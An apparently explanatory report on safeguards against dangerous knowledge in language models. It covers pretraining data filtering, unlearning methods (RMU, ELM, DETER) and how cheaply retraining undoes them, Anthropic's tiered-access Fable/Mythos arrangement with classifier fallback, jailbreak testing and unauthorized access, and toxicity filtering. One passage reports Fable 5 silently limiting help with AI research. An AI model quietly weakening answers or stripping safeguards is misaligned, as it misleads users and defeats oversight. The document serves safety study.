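The objection is more serious for Zhang and colleagues. They left out the descriptive sets so that gaps in factual knowledge would not affect the results, so all of their questions depend on values. They also put Rawls's principles in the prompt. When GLM-5.1 switched from "neither group" to "Black Americans", it may have used a fact it had not been using before, or it may have adopted the value in the prompt. Giving the models the same principles without the two stages produced a smaller change, so the wording alone does not explain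 the result. But asking for a label could also have made the model follow the principles more closely. In a fairer test, the question would state the value, and the model would only have to pick the answer that follows from it.

The objection mostly does not apply to the descriptive results. Whether women are overrepresented in an occupation does not depend on anyone's politics, so a prompt that makes a model answer that question incorrectly makes the model worse.

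### Why erasure worked on the CVs

Making Llama represent race reduced its bias, while Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring by making models unable to use race. One reason these opposite methods both worked is that the tasks differ. The hiring experiment compared matched CVs, so the right answer was always equal treatment. Race has no proper use in judging whether someone can run a computer network, so a model that ignores it loses nothing it needs for that decision.

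The bias also seems to have arisen differently in the two tasks. In the hiring experiment, it came through the model's representation of race, so neutralising that representation removed most of the bias. In the word-matching task, the link between "black" and "revolver" apparently came from the word's meaning as a colour. Neutralising race would probably have left that link in place and disabled any safeguard that depended on recognising race.

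An employer who removes the concept of religion from a model while it screens CVs would have to restore it before asking the model whether an applicant can wear a hijab at work, because the answer depends on her religion. Removing race from the model also doesn't have to settle whether a company should practise affirmative action. A company that wants more Black engineers can consider race when it decides where to advertise, and still use the edited model to screen the CVs it receives.

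## Keeping hazardous biology out of a model's training

An employer that runs an edited model on its own computers can switch the edit off whenever a task needs the missing concept, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control the copies people download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer cannot see how people use those copies or withdraw them. The developer also cannot stop them from deleting a separate program that screens out dangerous requests.

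Training the model to refuse those requests gives little protection, because the facts stay in the model and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards. The main argument for filtering the training data is that removing a model's refusals would expose nothing dangerous if the model had never learned any hazardous biology.

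### Leaving out one document in twelve

To test the idea, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. Each model read 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The last 50 billion came from a final training stage with a higher share of specialised and instructional material.

The filter they designed has two stages.

1. A program searches every document for terms on a list, which another language model drew up from papers on dual-use biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in. About 92% of documents pass here, at very little cost.
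2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain dual-use biology. The program deletes those that score above a threshold.

The second stage, a classifier, keeps harmless documents that the first stage would remove, such as a news report that happens to contain two of the listed terms. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. But the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the first 500 billion tokens of training they skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two listed terms, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in the final stage of training, and only for the more weakly filtered models. Filtering removed 4.96% of that stage's documents for those models and 9.36% for the strongly filtered ones.

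O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless, but a model's score is a rough indication of more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers were surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little damage, and concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

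Other attempts have had weaker results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. They add that developers seldom disclose how much text they removed, which makes such differences hard to explain.

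In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced it had removed data related to hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures, and still beat its predecessor. Hacking may be harder to filter out than virology because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

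### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues next trained their models on text about dual-use biology, as an attacker might. Such training had usually defeated earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models improved, but after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens they still scored well below the unfiltered model.

Filtering also kept working after harmless retraining. The researchers compared it with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to scramble a model's activations whenever it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on general encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from the same articles. A company could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to its own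 documents.

Filtered models can still use hazardous facts that someone supplies, and they did well on 1,000 questions that came with summaries of the relevant biology papers. Circuit breaking prevented models from using supplied facts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the facts.

In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness mattered little, since anyone who can find the documents can read them without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) has since changed position, based on knowing how to code but still getting enormous help from AI coding agents. Similarly, a capable model could help people use documents they already have. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient for open models and worries that the original study made it look too effective.

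### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from the beginning, which is extremely expensive for a large one. Unlearning is much cheaper because it starts from a finished model. A standard method is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It fine-tunes the model to produce meaningless activations for hazardous text and unchanged activations for everything else. In outline, it minimises

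‖*h*(hazardous text) − *r*‖² + *α*‖*h*(other text) − *h*₀(other text)‖²

Here *h* is the activation in a chosen layer, *h*₀ is its value before unlearning, *r* is a fixed random vector, and *α* sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. The first term pulls the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same random point, so later layers cannot use them to identify the passage's subject.

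Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the model itself to classify which text belongs to the unwanted subject. It then makes a small adjustment to the weights so that the model is less likely to write such text.

RMU and ELM both leave most of the network as pretraining made it. If the later layers can still use the information, retraining only has to undo the change that blocked access, not teach the model biology again. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw this pattern with RMU, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they retrained the model on medical text, its errors fell steeply almost at once, whereas a model trained on filtered data improved gradually. ELM has done well against adversarial prompts, but that doesn't guarantee it will resist retraining. It probably shares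 RMU's weakness because it also makes a small change to a model that has already learned the facts.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 essay, reports stronger evidence that the facts survive. Its author and Aghyad Deeb applied RMU and two other methods to sets of unrelated facts, then ran a relearning test like Kaleem's. Learning the year of one event does not help a model guess the year of another, so if a model recovers facts it was not retaught, they must have remained in its weights. No method came close to halving the models' accuracy on these untaught facts. The essay concludes that current unlearning is "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

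The essay suggests teaching a model false facts so that it cannot tell which of its beliefs are true. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by adding rewritten biology papers to the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the false papers still made the models familiar with the subject. Teaching false facts could also misinform an honest user.

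### Filtering words instead of documents

A long article about indoor farming may mention salmonella in a single sentence, and a filter that works on whole documents can't remove that sentence without discarding the article. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term depending on context. In the more effective version of the method, a blank marker replaces each medical token during training, and the model isn't trained to predict the marker.

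They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. They measured the size of the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. That was about one 7,000th of the computing used to train the largest token-filtered model, and about one 30th for document filtering. The gap grew with the size of the model.

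The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little medicine the model knew when its training ended. It does not mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much work. The figure also seems to depend on extending a trend line, since the amounts of computing used to train the models varied by much less than 7,000-fold. In more direct tests, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model did. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

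Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. Chen and colleagues similarly found that when a filter for weapons data removed too much, performance fell first in chemistry and biology.

### Refusing medicine without understanding it

A model that lacks medical knowledge may still answer medical questions wrongly, for example by calling bone cysts bacteria. Its developer would want it to decline instead, but a model trained on almost no medical text might have trouble recognising a medical question. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

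The model trained with medical tokens replaced by blanks refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. After the same training, the model built from filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model was recognising its own unfamiliarity with the words. A health question contains terms that it had rarely or never learned to predict, so it could learn to refuse whenever it met such terms. Probes support this explanation. The filtered models' activations distinguished medical from other tokens almost as well as an unfiltered model's, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Filtering had removed the facts and the finer distinctions, and left a crude concept of medicine as a whole. (Toxic language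 is different, because abusive sentences are mostly made of familiar words.)

This would be enough for a public chatbot that refuses every question about dangerous biology, but not for a model that has to judge how dangerous a question is. If all virology looks unfamiliar to the model, a question about storing a vaccine may look much like one about making a virus more harmful. A developer could not easily teach the model to answer the first and refuse the second, and a biosecurity team could not rely on it to decide which requests to investigate first. The experiment used medicine and small models, so nobody yet knows how well the result carries over to real hazards. But a larger filtered model would face the same difficulty if its filter removed the text that explains how harmless and dangerous questions differ.

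### Training against the removed text

Filtering does not control how the model behaves on the missing subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the removed text to push the model away from the subject during training. They also used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous biology. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens, and trained the model normally on the rest. After every 50 training steps, they added one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents.

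The table compares four methods in models with about a billion weights. The first three columns of numbers show how much each method increased the models' errors on test questions, compared with no filtering. The last column shows how many tokens of medical text the model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens to catch up |
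|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Before any retraining, RMU appears to have removed the most medical knowledge, but its effect was among the quickest to disappear with retraining, so a developer who tested only the finished model would have chosen the wrong method. Undoing DETER took 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering, and DETER did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than token filtering or RMU.

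Twenty times as much is still very little text. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, 0.10 million tokens is about the length of one novel, and 2.09 million is about 20 novels, or only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi found that undoing DETER took more than five times as much retraining for their largest model as for their smallest. But the largest model was also pretrained on about nine times as much text, so the retraining needed fell from about 0.017% of the pretraining data to 0.010%.

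These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 305 million tokens that did not restore O'Brien and colleagues' models. The results probably differ partly because the two studies measured different things. A model may quickly learn to predict the typical wording of medical articles but take much longer to learn specific facts. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the DETER model caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting medical text long before the retraining ended, but at the end it was still worse than the document-filtered model at medical questions.

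Relearning speed is also an imperfect measure of how much hazardous knowledge a model contains. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that rewriting a model's weights can slow retraining even when the model's behaviour and training data stay the same.

### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that a single retraining run like those in O'Brien and colleagues' study would now cost less than $100 in computing. The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues thought obtaining the text might be the real obstacle, because WMDP's questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be harder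 to assemble.

Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data and then measured how much it cost to put the knowledge back. Even for their largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost at most about $80, not counting the work of finding the sequences. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may be a more serious obstacle in much larger models.

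As the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. The evidence does not support publishing weights on the strength of filtering alone. Filtering stops people who can only type questions from getting facts the model never learned. It also makes misuse harder for people who can retrain the model, but a well-prepared attacker can manage the extra work. Unlearning gives even less protection once the weights are public.

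### Doctors, vaccine researchers and biosecurity staff

The unchanged general scores in O'Brien and colleagues' study are good news for most users, but they barely measure the effect on people who need the missing knowledge. One of the general tests left out biology altogether. Another covered school and college biology but omitted virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. The hazardous questions cover viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Doctors use them in gene therapy and in some vaccines. The benchmark counts a filtered model's failure on a question about viral vectors as an improvement in safety, even though it makes the model less useful to a vaccine researcher.

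The closest to a direct measurement of that loss comes from the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, agreement for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. Virus researchers using the filtered models would therefore have missed nearly two thirds of the improvement. For other proteins, the two gains were almost identical.

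The loss also varied between virus families. It was clearest for retroviruses, which include HIV, while two other families showed almost none. A filter can therefore make a model less useful to HIV researchers while barely reducing its capability with some of the other viruses the filter was meant to cover.

A filtered model's usefulness to doctors depends on how broadly the developer filters. Rathi and Radford removed medicine on purpose, so their models would be useless in a clinic. A filter for weapons-related biology would leave most of medicine in, but it might remove some material on infectious diseases, especially if the developer skips the second stage, as O'Brien and colleagues mostly did. A doctor might not notice the gap, because a filtered model can give a fluent wrong answer where an unfiltered one would be right. Training the filtered model to refuse such questions would at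 least make the gap visible.

Filtering probably hurts biosecurity staff the most. Their work is mostly telling dangerous biology from harmless biology, and filtering seems to weaken a model's ability to make that kind of distinction. None of these studies tested a filtered model on that work. A simple experiment would be to have filtered and unfiltered models rank the same requests by danger, and compare both rankings with an expert's.

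Supplying documents can reduce these drawbacks. A filtered model can answer a doctor's question from a medical guideline that the doctor gives it, just as it could answer O'Brien and colleagues' questions from the summaries. A laboratory with the right data and skills could also retrain an open model for its own research. Attackers can use the same two methods, but if developers found a way to make the model's ignorance permanent, vaccine researchers would be unable to restore the knowledge too.

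### Versions that lack some knowledge

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* proposes making several versions of a model, each lacking certain sets of facts. A model for vaccine research would keep its knowledge of virology, which an assistant that writes software doesn't need. The essay considers AI systems that pursue their own goals as well as human misuse. A system that knows no biology would find it hard to threaten people with a biological weapon, whatever its goals. The same reasoning applies to knowledge of software vulnerabilities, except in models that work on computer security.

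The essay concedes that a sufficiently capable system could work out missing facts for itself. Readers of O'Brien's posts also object that a model with a general understanding of chemistry and biology may be able to reconstruct what a filter removed, and that the only sure way to prevent this would be to make the model worse at science or reasoning. The objection is weaker for facts that people discovered only through long laboratory work, since reasoning alone may not recover them. The essay puts virology in this group. But O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

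Cost is a more immediate problem, because filtering requires a separate pretraining run for each version of a model, so three versions cost about three times as much as one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a cheaper method that confines each sensitive subject to its own part of the network during a single run. The developer can then delete a part to produce a version without that subject. In tests at several model sizes, these versions performed much like models trained on filtered data. A developer could publish the version without virology and keep the complete one on its own computers for trusted users.

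## One model with dangerous knowledge and different rules for different users

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can also leave all the knowledge in and restrict who can use it. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can pay to use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to security and life sciences professionals it has vetted.

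### Passing blocked requests to a weaker model

Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for risky content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, for biology, staff write rules about what to allow and train the classifier on examples that follow them. They also leave a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. Since August 2026 Fable has answered most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology, but not about virology, toxicology or molecular design. In cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September version was allowed to look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) but not to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them.

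When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology in most of Anthropic's applications. Businesses that connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. Anthropic introduced the fallback in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8 and told the user each time. It did the same with suspected distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks with the classifiers on and the fallback off, the model made no progress, but nobody in those tests was trying to bypass the safeguards.

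Some of this checking works only because the model has the dangerous concepts. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a probe reads Opus 5's activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the request and the answer. Erasing the concept of a cyberattack could leave that probe with little to detect.

### Project Glasswing and the needs of defenders

The main argument for keeping the knowledge, set out in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is that the people who protect software need it as much as attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known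 for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to find the flaws first.

Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June. But a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies checking, disclosing and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck. The count is therefore good evidence that the knowledge is useful to defenders, but weaker evidence that they are ahead of attackers.

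In biology, legitimate and harmful work can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell, and the model did better than specialised protein models. Gene therapy researchers need this ability to design viral vectors, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

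### Who can use Mythos

Since October 2026, security professionals have applied through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels of access. The table summarises its rules.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
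| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and a paid plan, and may have to take a live selfie. A security testing firm that wants Red Team access must show a recognised accreditation, membership of a professional body or recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level.

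Biologists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes only the biology safeguards. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

Vetting can help when an attacker and a defender type the same words, because a classifier that reads only the request cannot tell them apart. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for an exploit intends to misuse it, and vetting admits half of the honest applicants but only 1% of the attackers. For every 1,000 applicants, it admits about 500 honest people and an average of 0.01 attackers, so the share of attackers falls from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 50,000 people admitted. But it also turns away about 500 honest people for each attacker it stops.

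### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work. At the launch of Fable 5, the company reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varied widely between users, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the classifier flagged all of them, these would add only 3 percentage points to the overall rate, but a biologist would get the weaker model every time.

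Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. In August it reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were being passed to another model, and in September it reported about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards. It also described the second figure as a 60% reduction in false positives (wrongly flagged requests), but the two measures differ because some interventions are correct. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that now lets Fable search for vulnerabilities, rather than from a more accurate classifier. Neither figure measures how many harmful requests now get through.

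Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them shows roughly how much the safeguards hurt ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even with Opus 4.8 taking over the tasks that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged. On a test of scientific computing, the November versions scored 75.3% and 74.6%, a difference too small to mean much. People who work in the restricted subjects lose far more. Anthropic said in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It also announced more support for scientists that month, but still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models.

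The delay is short for some users. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude blocked a researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic had verified the researcher by the afternoon.

Researchers also objected that Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced language models without telling users, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic, which estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic, apologised and made it visible. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may mistake it for the model's best attempt and draw the wrong conclusion. Openly passing the request to another model avoids this problem.

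Mythos itself has become cheaper. Having the model read 100 million tokens of code and write 10 million tokens of analysis would have cost a security team $3,750 at the price set for Mythos Preview in April, which was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. With Mythos 5.2, at $8 and $40, it costs $1,200, the same as with Fable. The remaining extra expense is qualifying for Red Team access, which requires background checks, devices under the organisation's control and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. A large bank probably has these already, but a firm of three people may not.

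By default, Anthropic also keeps Fable and Mythos users' conversations for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some customers have exemptions, and the company is developing a system that would let businesses store the data themselves.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has similar arrangements. According to AppSec Santa, it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders in April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's cyber programme began. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. It acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

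OpenAI's biology programme requires a customer to cover claims by third parties if anyone uses the customer's login details in breach of the rules. This gives a university a strong reason to supervise its staff. But a small laboratory may be unable to take on that risk, and an independent biologist has no institution to apply through. Anthropic's cyber programme is more open at its lowest level because it accepts individuals, although many more people work alone in cybersecurity than in laboratory biology.

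### A restricted library for a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead leaving the hazardous facts out of the model and keeping them in a restricted library for trusted users. When a verified virologist asks a question, a program would find the relevant papers and add them to the prompt. Anyone else would get only what the filtered model knows. Their filtered models were able to use summaries of papers supplied in this way.

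The main advantage over Anthropic's arrangement is that tricking the model would reveal much less, because the facts are not in it. The developer could publish the weights while keeping the library private, and could withdraw one person's access to the library without changing the model. The disadvantage is that a model that has never learned virology may fail to connect one paper with another, or to notice that an experiment is unusually dangerous. Nobody has shown that a filtered model with a library can match a fully trained one in real research. A trusted user could also copy the documents and pass them on.

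A developer can also limit what people do with a fully informed model by putting it inside a product. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes Claude Security, a tool that lets business customers use Mythos 5 on code they have authorised it to assess. The tool looks for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. A company that only wants its own code fixed therefore doesn't need open-ended access to the model.

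### Unlearning only the harmful uses

Instead of separating users, a developer could try to train a model to lose the harmful uses of a concept and keep the harmless ones. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tested whether existing unlearning methods can do this. They collected 2,583 harmful answers from a language model, covering 68 concepts such as cybersecurity, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) and disinformation. For each answer, another model wrote a harmless question and answer about the same concept. Most earlier tests had compared harmful material with unrelated facts, so a method could pass them even if it removed the whole concept.

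They trained four models on both kinds of answer, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful ones. One method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the harmful answers less likely while still training the model on the harmless ones. The table shows how closely two models' replies matched the reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and stage | Harmful questions | Harmless questions |
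|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, before any of this training | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3B, trained on both kinds of answer | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3B, after gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 32B, before any of this training | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on both kinds of answer | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 32B, after gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmless uses along with the harmful ones. The larger model ended up much worse at the harmless questions than it had been at the start. Matching words is a crude measure, since a good answer can be worded differently, so Kale and Harris also had a language model score each reply. They subtracted the average harmfulness of the replies to harmful questions from the average helpfulness of the replies to harmless ones:

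separation = helpfulness − harmfulness

If both scores run from 0 to 1, a model that helps everyone with everything scores about 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that has lost the concept entirely scores 0 − 0 = 0. Only a model that tells the uses apart scores well. All four methods, including the RMU method used on hazardous biology, fell well short of a model trained only on the harmless answers. Their performance depended more on the concept and the model than on the method.

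This was in some ways an easy test. The researchers had only recently taught the models the harmful answers, whereas a developer would have to remove uses that a model had learned throughout pretraining. The harmful questions were also worded differently from the harmless ones. Even a perfect method of this kind could not distinguish a defender from an attacker if both asked for the same exploit.

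Another weakness of existing unlearning methods is that they often steer a model away from a few specific answers, which can leave related knowledge in place and damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. *Distinguishable Deletion*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, instead trains the model towards an "unknown" state, in which every token is about equally likely to come next. The training measures how even the probabilities are using free energy, a quantity calculated from the model's scores for all the tokens. In experiments, unlearning was more thorough and effective than with existing methods.

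A model that had never learned where someone was born would still give a higher probability to place names than to a comma, so equal probabilities don quite match real ignorance. A program could use this difference to detect the unnaturally even probabilities and have the model decline to answer instead of printing random words. The method preserves other knowledge, but it removes the harmless uses of the deleted knowledge along with the harmful ones.

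### Small firms, misused accounts and stolen weights

*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the consultancy Forrester, objects that vetting and cost widen the divide in cybersecurity between "haves and have-nots". The application rules support this. Independent testers cannot get Red Team access, however skilled they are, and a new firm without an accreditation has to wait until it is a year old. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. Hospitals abroad run much of the same software as American ones, so they benefit when an American partner finds a flaw in it, but they could not use Mythos to check their own systems.

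Admitting more people would be fairer but would create more opportunities for misuse. If each of *n* approved users independently has a probability *p* of misusing the model or losing control of their account in a year, the chance of at least one such incident is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance is about 10% for 1,000 users and 63% for 10,000. This risk is a reason to give most users the lowest level of access their work requires, as Anthropic's three levels allow.

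Limiting access to certain professions or selected partners does not guarantee good use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, mentions reports that three people had gained unauthorised access to Mythos when only selected partners were supposed to have it.

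The public version can also fail. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single way around the safeguards on many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

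Customers can also lose access to a model without warning, because somebody else runs it. Soon after the June launch, the US government banned exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic suspended access, and defenders who had relied on the models had to work without them. The ban lasted several weeks, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*.

Restricting one company's model has limited value if people can get similar abilities elsewhere. Forkast contrasts Anthropic's restrictions with Evo 2, a biology model that anyone can download. Restrictions matter more when the restricted model is much more capable than the freely available ones, as Anthropic believes Fable is. But a competitor can narrow that gap through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable's answers, and can then publish that model without safeguards.

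If someone stole or published the weights, Anthropic's arrangement would fail, because anyone with a copy could run the model without the classifiers or identity checks. Someone who stole a filtered model would still have to steal the library, or retrain the model on hazardous text, to get the dangerous knowledge.

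## Abusive language: filtering it out and still recognising it

A social media company may want a language model that never insults anyone but can detect insults in its users' posts. Keeping abuse out of the training data could help with the first aim but hinder the second. This conflict is older than the one over biology. In 2019, Google was already discarding every web page that contained a word from a list of obscenities when it prepared training data for T5, an early language model.

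### Less abuse, worse detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering affects both aims. They started from the web pages collected for T5, without the obscenity filter. Perspective, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, scored each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic, a label that covers insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on social groups. For each of five thresholds, the researchers deleted every document that scored above it and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on the rest. Then they measured how readily each model produced toxic text, and how well it identified toxic posts after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

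The table shows the changes for four of the thresholds, compared with a model trained on all the data. For the last row, the researchers removed the least toxic documents instead.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Identification of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% |
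| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +16% | +1.4% |

Filtering halved the toxic output and reduced identification by about a twentieth on average, but the loss was uneven. On two of the four sets of test posts, the strictest filter lowered the score by less than 2 points. On the hardest set, which comes from a collection designed to defeat classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The larger loss matters because a language model would be most useful for detecting disguised abuse, since a moderator can catch crude insults with a list of words.

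Having less text to learn from does not explain the loss. The model in the last row also had less text, and it identified abuse better than any of the others. For another model, the researchers removed more than half of the data because the documents looked badly written, and its identification of abuse improved by 1.8%. They fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before the test, but this did not make up for the missing toxic text. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise developers to make sure pretraining leaves a model able to recognise abuse, and to restrain its output later.

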